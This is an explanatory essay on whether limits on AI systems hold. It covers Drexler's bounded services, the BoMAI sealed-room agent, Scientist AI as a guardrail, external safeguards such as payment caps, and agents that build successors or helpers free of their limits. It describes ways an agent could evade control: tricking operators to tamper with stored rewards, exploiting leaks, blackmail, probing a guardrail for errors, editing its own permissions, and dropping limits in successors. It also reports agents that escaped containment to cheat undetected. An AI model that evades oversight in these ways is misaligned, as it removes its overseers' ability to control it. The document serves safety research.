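Suppose developers score a translation system by the quality of its output minus a penalty for the computing it uses. A component that plans lorry routes adds three points to the penalty and nothing to quality, so training removes it. A component that predicts what will please the customer might add three points to the penalty and five to quality, so training keeps it. Optimisation therefore removes useless abilities but can keep dangerous ones that are useful. Drexler suggests that developers can set the penalty higher than the real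 cost of computing. If they double the penalty, training removes the second component too, and the translations lose five points of quality.

Drexler would also control what enters and leaves each system. A component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. He admits that a system can infer some things it wasn't given, which was Bostrom's worry about narrow data, but he thinks such inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

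Other systems would design, train and test the services, which would not improve themselves. Each of those jobs would also have a budget and an end. Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents offer "no compelling value", since a collection of services that can produce new services could do the same work.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* agrees with much of this but objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. A foundation model used for a translation service may also be able to write code and plan routes. The developer can still limit each request to one text and a few seconds of computing, but those limits now depend on the software around the model, because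 the model itself has the unneeded abilities that Drexler expected training to remove.

Drexler lists other weaknesses himself. Good AI services would make it easier to build the risky agents they are meant to replace, and there is "no bright line" between the two. Interacting services might also behave like an agent together, even if none of them is one, and he says the conditions for avoiding this need more study. Some customers will also want systems with open-ended goals. His example is a reinforcement learner with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall, then crash a power grid to profit.

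### A sealed room and an episode that ends

Drexler argues from engineering practice, whereas Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a mathematical proof about one design. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

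At step $j$ of an episode with $m$ steps, numbered from 0, the agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{m-1}\big]$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the agent expects might happen. Every reward in the current episode counts in full, and later ones don't count at all.

The design depends on both the closed room and the limited objective. With a network connection, the agent could use power in the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ended. If its objective included rewards from the next year, it could persuade the operator to do something for it once the operator had left the room. With both limits in place, nothing the agent causes outside can affect the rewards in its objective, because the operator has already given all of them by the time the door opens.

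However, the agent also has to believe this. It learns how the world works by weighing a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. One model might predict the reward that the operator types. Another might predict the number stored in a certain cell of the computer's memory. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has altered the cell. But an agent using the second model might trick the operator, who would then leave the room and start a process that changes the stored number.

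Ordinary experience would never rule out the second model, so Cohen and colleagues bias the agent against it. Between episodes, a model may use unlimited memory to work out what has happened in the world. During an episode, it gets only $\ell$ memory cells, and its starting weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs only enough cells to track the room. A model in which outside events change the reward should need more. With $\beta = 0.1$, five extra cells make a model's starting weight 100,000 times smaller.

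Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Writing $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the model that the agent uses in episode $i$, their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\big] = 1$$

By making $\beta$ small enough, developers can make it as likely as they want, short of certainty, that the agent will always plan with a benign model from some episode onwards.

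The proof combines three facts:

1. The agent's chosen model eventually predicts almost perfectly.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model of the world would.
3. Any model that is almost perfectly accurate but not benign uses more memory than that.

A model that isn't benign can't satisfy all three, so the agent eventually stops choosing such models. Cohen and colleagues prove the first two facts from their other assumptions but assume the third.

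| Assumption | What it contributes | If it is only nearly true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's collection of models includes the true one | The agent's predictions become accurate | The proof no longer guarantees accurate predictions |
| Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than the true one | The memory penalty eventually rules them out | A single cheap exception could end up guiding the agent |
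| No information leaves the closed room | Power outside can't raise the current reward | A leak can make outside power useful again |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | The agent runs the algorithm in the proof | The theorem doesn't apply to the altered machine |

The argument depends most on the memory assumption. Developers can inspect a room and a computer, but the agent's record of rewards can't show which of two equally accurate models it should use. The assumption also has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign. A rival model might leave out details of the room that hardly affect its predictions and use the memory this saves to model the outside world. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible, but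 it doesn't test whether a memory penalty can separate two models of the same room.

A small leak in the room could also matter a great deal. Suppose honest work earns the agent 90 percent of the available reward. The agent then finds a plan that uses the leak and has a 95 percent chance of earning all the reward and a 5 percent chance of earning none. The agent prefers this plan because its expected reward is higher, however small the leak is.

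The theorem also doesn't specify when the episode $i_0$, after which the agent is safe, will occur. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too, because the agent will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A smaller $\beta$ might strengthen the final guarantee but slow the agent's learning, because the penalty also disfavors the true model whenever a cruder one uses less memory.

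Cohen and colleagues also prove that this safe agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes and steps in less and less often. This is a theoretical reply to Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, but nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

Even a practical version would have limited uses. The operator must give the reward before leaving, so the agent learns to produce answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. An operator who asks for a cancer treatment, for example, must score it before any clinical trial. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending in a better-informed team after a failure and asking the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. They also consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening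 damage outside, and reply that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. Doing nothing works against blackmail, but a treatment helps patients only if someone acts on the agent's advice.

### Understanding without acting

Michael Cohen also worked on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, which removes the reward as well. The proposal divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness. According to the paper, dangerous agency needs all three, so developers could keep the intelligence and remove the goals. As an extra precaution, Scientist AI has very limited means to act, since it can only answer questions with probabilities.

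The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others when everything else is equal. A bird classifier that only learns the probability of each label has no such preference, but it would gain one if its developer made it count every mistake about ravens twice. Similarly, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but developers usually add goals afterwards by training it to follow instructions and earn approval.

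Scientist AI has two components. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The inference machine doesn't just pick the best theory. It combines all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given the data:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_T P(T \mid \text{data})\,P(\text{answer} \mid T)$$

Suppose someone asks whether a software patch will crash a hospital's computers. Under one theory, which has an 80 percent chance of being right, the risk is 0.5 percent. Under another, which has a 20 percent chance, the risk is 30 percent. The combined risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.4 percent. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1 percent, it shouldn't install the patch, though it would have if it had relied only on the more likely theory.

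The designers have three ways of keeping hidden goals out. As with the bird classifier, training doesn't reward the system for what its answers cause. Each question also has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose a different answer to influence someone. And the system keeps no memory between questions in which it could store a plan.

Human writing is another possible source of goals, because people lie, boast and try to persuade. The designers therefore label statements in the training data according to where they came from, which they call epistemic contextualisation. If a manufacturer writes that its product is safe, the system learns that the manufacturer said so. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the system should judge separately, using all the available evidence, whether the product is safe. The designers want the system to explain why people say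 things without picking up their motives.

Predictions can also influence events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may help that candidate win. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect. This removes any advantage from a self-fulfilling forecast, but it can make the forecast less useful. If depositors would panic on reading a report about their bank, a forecast that assumes nobody reads the report will leave out the panic.

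According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero has since tried to strengthen the safety case. In the formal version from July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can honestly forecast what agents will do without being an agent. They also argue that safety and accuracy support each other, because the constraints that keep the predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception. For example, a lie about the hospital patch would have to fit the predictor's answers about the patch's code, the hospital's backups and similar patches elsewhere, and each extra false answer would make the predictor less accurate.

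According to the 2025 paper, a real neural network will only approximate the ideal probabilities, which leaves some room for other influences on its answers. If the correct answer is 6.4 percent and training tolerates errors of half a percentage point, the system could answer anything from 5.9 to 6.9 percent. The paper says more computing power should shrink these errors, whereas more computing power makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. This is an advantage of the design, provided that the errors also shrink on the unusual questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

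The first versions may offer weaker assurance. The 2025 plan was to start by adapting an existing frontier model, which could retain tendencies from its earlier training. Only the long-term version would be trained from scratch on the new objective.

Usefulness is a harder problem, because many customers want an AI that does things. The 2025 paper explains how easily someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and report back what happened. The 2026 guarantees don't prevent this, as Bengio and colleagues say, because they cover goals that arise inside the predictor but not goals that a user supplies.

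LawZero's answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a system to "watch, judge, and block" the models that companies already run. Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million in September 2026.

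A guardrail has to withstand an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand. If an agent proposes a thousand different harmful actions, and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. This is the same nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that a predictor blocks actions instead of a list of bans. The 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the guardrail. A developer could also stop the agent after its first few rejected proposals.

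### Safeguards that do not depend on motives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the protection outside the AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people can still decide how much power to give AI systems, and that controlling that power is a better way to intervene than trying to shape the systems' motives.

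Many of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and fail-safes put it into a safe state when something goes wrong. Designers can also make its actions reversible, and auditors can check its performance before and during use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would either approve actions without scrutinizing them or make the system too slow to compete.

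Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent can pay only approved suppliers, each payment can be at most £500, and a circuit breaker stops it after 20 payments in an hour. It can therefore lose at most £10,000 an hour, whether it is honest, confused or trying to steal. The company doesn't need to know if the agent is rational. The drawback is that the agent can't pay an urgent £600 bill, so someone else has to deal with it.

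The £10,000 figure holds only if the agent's permissions are set correctly. If a configuration mistake lets the agent edit the list of suppliers or raise its own payment limit, it could lose more than that. A rational agent would be more likely than a simple program to notice the mistake and use it. The limit also applies to each agent separately, so a company that runs fifty of them could lose £500,000 an hour even if every limit works.

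Narayanan and Kapoor think the way organisations adopt technology provides further protection. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

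*Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why this kind of gradual testing may not cover the most important case, where an AI has options that would let it cause a catastrophe. People's safety then depends on the AI rejecting those options, and they can't directly test whether it will without exposing themselves to the same danger. A system that chooses actions for their consequences might also handle small purchases well in order to get access to a power grid.

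In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody should have to rely on one system's choices in this way, because human control and other institutions would stand between the AI and a disaster. Whether these safeguards work depends partly on how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in some persuasion tests the subjects had nothing to lose, or only a £20 bonus. If they are wrong about persuasion, an AI could get around the safeguards by persuading the people who run them.

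*AI is not normal technology* disputes a different step. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The incidents of 2026 make that expectation harder to rely on. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

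The calculation of the invoice agent's maximum loss holds whatever the agent is like, so these criticisms don't affect it. But companies may not keep such limits tight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish, though they expect the added risk to discourage companies from giving up too much control. However, a tight limit is inconvenient every day, because the agent can't pay some bills, and it helps only when something goes wrong. If the company raises the payment limit to £5,000 to save its staff some work, the most that one agent can lose in an hour rises to £100,000.

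## The view that some limits hold and others do not

Krueger suspects that an agent will correct some kinds of irrationality but never others. If so, the strong thesis is wrong, but some limits will still fail. This view falls between those of Omohundro, who expects a capable system to replace its bad reasoning with better reasoning, and Drexler, who expects it to keep the reasoning its designers gave it. On Krueger's view, whether a limit lasts depends on what kind of change would break it and whether anything will cause that change.

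### What self-improvement cannot reach

Krueger's comparison with adding one comes from the ordinal numbers, which describe positions in an order. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, $\omega$, comes after all of them, followed by $\omega + 1$. Adding one to a finite ordinal always gives another finite ordinal, but starting from $\omega$, a single step reaches $\omega + 1$. Krueger suggests that rationality may be similar, in that an agent has to start with a certain kind of rationality before it can gain more by improving itself. He adds that rationality doesn't really lie on a single scale.

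Suppose a program chooses which orders a warehouse ships, is designed to maximise only today's profit, and can edit its own code. A faster search would add £5 to today's profit, so the program installs one. Adding code to plan ahead would cost £2 of computing today and earn £40 next week. The program gives next week's £40 no weight, so it counts the change as a £2 loss and rejects it. It could speed up its search a thousand times and become very good at its job without ever starting to plan ahead.

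The comparison doesn't show which flaws an agent can't fix. The warehouse program would fix a mistake in its arithmetic, and some decision theories even imply that an agent should adopt a different one.

Samuel Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) contains a theorem that is a formal analogue of the comparison. Alexander measures an AI's mathematical knowledge with programs that print other programs. A program's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the levels of all the programs it prints. A program that stops without printing anything therefore has level 0, a program that prints only that one has level 1, and a program that prints one of every finite level has level $\omega$. An AI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the levels of all the programs that it knows to have a level.

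Suppose one AI, the parent, builds another, the child. The parent knows the child's full code and knows that the child believes only true things.

1. From the code, the parent can write a program that prints every program of this kind that the child could ever identify.
2. Because the parent knows that the child is truthful, it knows that everything on the list qualifies. The program that prints the list therefore qualifies too.
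3. That program's level equals the child's score. The parent knows that the program qualifies, so the parent's score must be higher.

The score therefore drops with each generation. Because the score is an ordinal, it can't keep dropping forever, so a line in which each parent creates its child alone and fully understands it must end. The same reasoning applies to an AI that rewrites itself.

Alexander points out that if two AIs each write part of the child and keep their code secret from each other, neither knows the whole program, and the proof no longer applies. The score also covers only mathematical knowledge, so a child with a lower score might still be faster and better at practical work. Because the score doesn't measure how far an AI chooses actions for their consequences, the theorem can't confirm Krueger's suspicion. The theorem's conditions are also strict. An AI can print an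 exact copy of itself, but an ideal truthful AI that knows its own code can't know that the copy is truthful. Any AI willing to build a successor it hasn't verified falls outside the theorem, and human developers already train systems whose truthfulness nobody has proved.

### Random change and selection

Random changes and evolutionary pressure can still give an agent a way of reasoning it would never have chosen. Krueger therefore thinks studies of ideal reasoners may be less useful than they seem.

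Suppose the warehouse's owner runs 1,000 copies of the program, and a random error makes one of them plan ahead. Each month the owner deletes the half that earned least and duplicates the half that earned most. If planning ahead always puts a copy in the top half, two copies will plan ahead after one month, four after two months and 512 after nine. After ten months, every copy will. This happens without any copy deciding to become less short-sighted, and the owner may know only that profits have changed.

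Steven Byrnes, the commenter who pictured a flat plain, first claimed that no systematic force acts on an AI's basic goals and habits of choice. He allowed two exceptions, which were random drift, which favours designs that can exist in many forms, and programmers, who can shut a system down and rewrite it. When another reader described agents that would build successors without their own flaws, Byrnes extended his list to six. That is a large concession, although most of the reader's examples were agents already almost perfectly rational.

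Krueger replies to Byrnes that random errors don't push any single system towards rationality, but selection among many systems can favour the ones that happen to move that way. Self-modification might push a single system directly. Krueger knows many arguments that it would, but they all seem to him to assume something about how the AI works inside.

A developer who relies on a system's short-sightedness therefore has to examine both the system and how people choose between its versions. In the warehouse example, the owner could remove the advantage of planning ahead by judging each copy on its profit for the day and ignoring the monthly total.

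Krueger doubts the strong thesis, but he argues that a system could be very dangerous with hardly any rationality. His extreme example is a substance that turns any matter into copies of itself once a minute. It would consume the Earth in less than a day without a plan or a model of the world. Shah replied that this gives researchers little to act on, because developers are trying to make AI more intelligent, not to make it replicate quickly. Krueger's more realistic worry is a seriously flawed system that is still much faster than people and better at the skills that matter in a conflict.

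### Whether short-sightedness is irrational

Shah and Krueger also disagreed about which limits might fail if an AI became rational. Krueger asked about an agent that cares only about the next hundred-millionth of a second. Shah considered it rational and competent, with preferences that just seem odd to people. Similarly, a person who wants to eat ice cream in the next half hour and doesn't care much about what happens after that isn't making a mistake.

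They came closer to agreeing once they distinguished two ways of caring about only five seconds. An agent with a fixed deadline cares about the next five seconds, and two seconds later it cares about only the remaining three. An agent with a moving window always cares about the next five seconds. Its preferences conflict over time, because it will soon care about moments that it now ignores. Shah agreed that the agent with the moving window seems less rational.

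This matters for capability control because greater rationality should help an agent pursue its preferences without changing them. A more rational agent has no reason to drop short-sightedness if it is a consistent preference, but may have a reason to interfere with its later self if short-sightedness makes what it wants now conflict with what it will want later. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, has a fixed deadline within each episode. A learner with a small but positive discount factor $\gamma$ has no deadline, but its preferences don't conflict over time, because each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

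### People who want agents

Byrnes and Shah think the main danger comes from people. Byrnes had always seen the worry about rational AI as a practical one. People want to achieve things in the real world, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, and an agent that pursues the goal is usually the best way to achieve it, until the agent becomes too powerful to control. Some developers will try to build something else and fail. Even if all of today's developers agreed not to build such agents, it would be hard to make everyone on Earth keep to the agreement forever.

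A person using an AI has goals, so Shah reasons that the person and the AI together must be goal-directed. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system that leaves all the goal-directedness to the person, but developers have some idea of how to build an agent. Shah therefore expects them to build agents, although he thinks they could build systems that aren't agents, and gives Google Maps as an example.

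Krueger agrees that these incentives are the larger risk, but keeps them separate from convergent rationality. A well-enforced ban on building agents would work if agents exist only because people build them. But if non-agents can turn into agents as they grow more capable, agents could still appear even if everyone obeyed the ban.

Limits on how capable any AI becomes could help in both cases. Krueger now campaigns for them through the organisation Evitable, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He wants governments to enforce international limits, and has suggested that the most robust way to end the race to superintelligence is to stop making advanced AI chips. These proposals go further than Bostrom's methods, which restrict what a capable system can do.

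*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, combines both causes in one argument. It asserts that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies are making them agentic because customers want it. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the causes and adds a third, which is that a developer with no interest in agency may find that training an agent is the cheapest way to get a task done. Carlsmith compares this to buyers who want tables when the cheapest wood is flammable. They create a demand for flammable tables, even if they would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

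Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and would be substantially reassured to learn that other systems could do the same work. He also warns against assuming that an AI must plan because people plan when they do the same job, since predictions of that sort have a poor record.

Gwern Branwen makes a detailed case for usefulness in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in this essay, only supplies information, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern's economic argument is that those people become the slowest part of the process. If human review takes a share $h$ of the total time, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

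$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If review takes half of a process's time and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the whole process runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. A competitor that drops the review gets the full tenfold gain.

People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, some of which were slips of the mouse.

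Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data, how long to think and which tools to use. Suppose a system needs to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug, out of about a thousand possible doses. If it learns from doses picked at random, it may need hundreds of results to find the exact one. If it can choose which doses to test, it can start in the middle, rule out half the range and repeat, which takes about ten tests.

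This argument supports goal-directedness less than it appears to. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's selection of which words in a sentence to focus on. A translation system can do this well without having a goal for what happens after it delivers the translation. Critics of the essay also argue that most of the intelligence in an AI agent can come from a large model trained to predict fixed data. The drug tester is a harder case for them because its choices affect the data it receives, while the bird classifier was harmless because its outputs had no such effect.

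A tool may also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool AI asked to find the best plan its owner's resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The tool can give this advice without wanting power, even if its owner never wanted an agent.

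Companies and their staff are taking up agents quickly. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

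Organisations can use more AI agents and still have a person check the changes agents make to their most important systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. A drop this large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it suggests that organisations can resist the pressure Gwern describes.

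### How strong the evidence has to be

Abram Demski, the commenter who asked for strong arguments or technology that would make the thesis false, thinks it is a mistake to act on whether the thesis is more likely true than false. He argues that most of its practical consequences follow if it has even a 1 percent chance of being true. He doesn't hold the thesis himself, but says he thinks it isn't obviously false.

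A claim doesn't deserve this treatment just because nobody has disproved it. Demski notes that it would have made no sense to demand proof that atomic bombs wouldn't become rational before anyone tested them. The concern needs a reason specific to AI, and one he suggests is that the intelligent things found in nature are fairly rational compared with unintelligent ones. He adds that even if the thesis were false, someone could turn a safe system into an agent, for instance by asking a powerful generative model to imitate one.

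Suppose the thesis has a 1 percent chance of being true, and a limit will certainly fail if it is. How serious that risk is depends on what the limit protects. The invoice agent's payment rules cap the loss at £10,000 an hour, so the expected loss is at most £100 an hour, which a company might accept. If the failure would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and a developer would need far better evidence before relying on the limit.

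Krueger replied that he basically agreed, but that he didn't share the aim Demski's argument suggested, which was to find solutions that people can be highly confident in. He would rather reduce the risk of catastrophe as fast as possible. In practice, this means giving more priority to improving the safety of methods that look unsafe, such as reinforcement learning with a reward learned from people.

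For example, suppose most developers will use a method that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Researchers could spend a year lowering that risk to 8 percent, or they could spend it on a design that is almost certainly safe but that only one developer in twenty would adopt. If the risk is spread evenly among developers, the safe design lowers the total to about 9.5 percent. Improving the unsafe method therefore removes four times as much risk, although the method is still far too dangerous for Demski to call safe.

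The two standards conflict less than the exchange suggests, because Demski's suits deciding whether to rely on a limit and Krueger's suits deciding what to research. In his original post, Krueger wrote that if the world had already coordinated well on AI safety, he would want developers to act as if the thesis were true until they had overwhelming evidence against it, which is close to Demski's standard.

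### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), a map of disputed claims, lists convergent rationality separately from the incentive to build agents and from the possibility that agents arise by accident. It also records confusion about whether the convergence is a theoretical property of AI systems, a product of how people describe them, or just a result of incentives. Supporters of the three views tend to give different answers to these questions:

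| Question | Capable systems work around limits | Rationality is a design choice | Some limits hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an agent that can change itself or build helpers remove its own limits? | Yes, where they get in the way of its goals | Not if designers keep each task bounded and control redesign | It will remove some and may never reach others |
| Can a system get from its surroundings what developers withheld? | Yes, if it has enough options to search | Not through a sealed room or tight permissions | Sometimes, even without understanding the limit |
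| Will a short-sighted system stay short-sighted? | Not reliably | Yes, if its objective and surroundings give it no use for the future | It depends on whether selection rewards planning ahead |
| Will training produce goals that nobody asked for? | Probably, as tasks get harder | Not if the effects of its outputs never influence training | Possibly, even if the strong thesis is false |
| Will people build agents anyway? | Yes, because agents are useful | Bounded services could do most of the work | Yes, and this is the larger risk |
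| What would justify relying on a limit? | A deep understanding of how the system works | A proof with checkable assumptions, or a firm cap on the damage | Evidence in proportion to the harm if the limit fails |

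## Do limits on aims and effort survive when an agent can build helpers?

A developer can limit what an agent aims at or how hard it tries. But an agent that can write software can also build a helper to work on its behalf, or a successor, which may be a changed version of itself. Neither has to have the same limits as the original. So even a flaw that an agent would never correct in itself can be absent from its successor.

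### Flaws that successors don't inherit

One commenter on Krueger's post imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers made it wrongly certain that 51 is prime. No evidence can change the agent's mind, because it gives the statement a probability of 1. When it builds a successor, it has no reason to hard-code the belief, because it expects any competent system to work out that 51 is prime. The successor divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and doesn't share the mistake.

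A developer might limit an agent by giving it a false belief, such as certainty that its computer has no network connection. The agent would never look for a connection, but if it writes a successor that checks its own hardware, the successor will find one. The agent hasn't reasoned its way around the limit, since it still believes there is no connection.

An agent can also drop a preference when it builds a successor. The same commenter describes an agent that wants paperclips but would hate for anyone to print one particular 64-character string. The string will almost certainly never appear by chance, so the only person likely to print it is someone who has learned about the preference and wants to threaten the agent. The agent therefore leaves the preference out of its successor, so that nobody has a reason to make the threat. This is an exception to Omohundro's expectation that a rational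 agent will protect its utility function from change.

The commenter admits that these agents are only "almost rational", meaning each is a rational agent with one small flaw. An agent whose reasoning is muddled throughout, as people's often is, might not lose its flaws this way.

### A decision theory that replaces itself

An agent may also replace the rule it uses to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each action by what the action will cause. Such an agent does badly when someone can predict its choices.

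Suppose an agent can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor examines its code and puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box, so a causal agent takes both. The predictor expected this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

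Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and the predictor will examine its code on Tuesday. Rewriting itself to take only the closed box will cause the predictor to put in $1 million, so a causal agent makes the change. But if another predictor examined the code on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect that prediction. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined the code after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before.

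Many critics of causal decision theory prefer updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows whichever policy would have been best to adopt before it learned anything about its situation. An updateless agent takes one box in both cases. The causal agent's successor does not take one box in both, and it has no reason to change later. Krueger, crediting an explanation by the researcher Jessica Taylor, writes that "you have to have been UDT all along".

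This partly supports convergent rationality, because the agent replaces its own way of reasoning without anyone telling it to. It also counts against it, because the agent stops short of the theory that critics of causal decision theory consider rational. Some people also think causal decision theory was right, and that the agent has only adapted to predictors who reward a certain kind of behaviour, rather than corrected a mistake.

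### Whether an agent can trust its successor

An agent that keeps its own goals may still worry that a successor won't share them. *Tiling agents*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The original agent needs a reason to trust every later version.

If the agents reason by formal proof, the original could try to prove that whatever its successor concludes will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits such proofs. It shows that a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

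Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a successor with the same axioms and rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. Since they share axioms, the agent would be showing that its own proofs of safety are reliable. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. An agent with consistent axioms therefore can't approve the successor in this way.

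An agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could approve one with even weaker axioms, much as the scores fall from parent to child in Alexander's theorem. Krueger thinks the problem may strengthen his comparison with the ordinals, because an agent might be unable to rationally endorse a qualitatively different form of reasoning.

The obstacle keeps a limit in place only if the agent refuses to build anything it hasn't proved safe. An agent that accepts good evidence of safety, as human engineers do, can build helpers, but it then faces the same problem as its own developers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent that creates intelligent subsystems while it thinks has to keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals.

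### Satisficers

Limits on effort raise a different problem, because an agent may be able to hand its work to something that tries harder. A satisficer is an agent that stops looking for a better plan once it has one that is good enough. Suppose a developer tells a satisficer to reach an expected score of at least 90 out of 100. Doing the work itself would give 90. Building a maximiser, a system that always picks the plan with the highest expected score, would give 97. Both plans meet the target, so the satisficer has no reason to prefer one over the other.

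The researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If $U$ is the quantity that the agent cares about, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser is at work}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer is at work}]$$

Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, giving the job to a maximiser will normally reach the target too. If the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily edit its own code, becoming a maximiser may be less work than following the plan.

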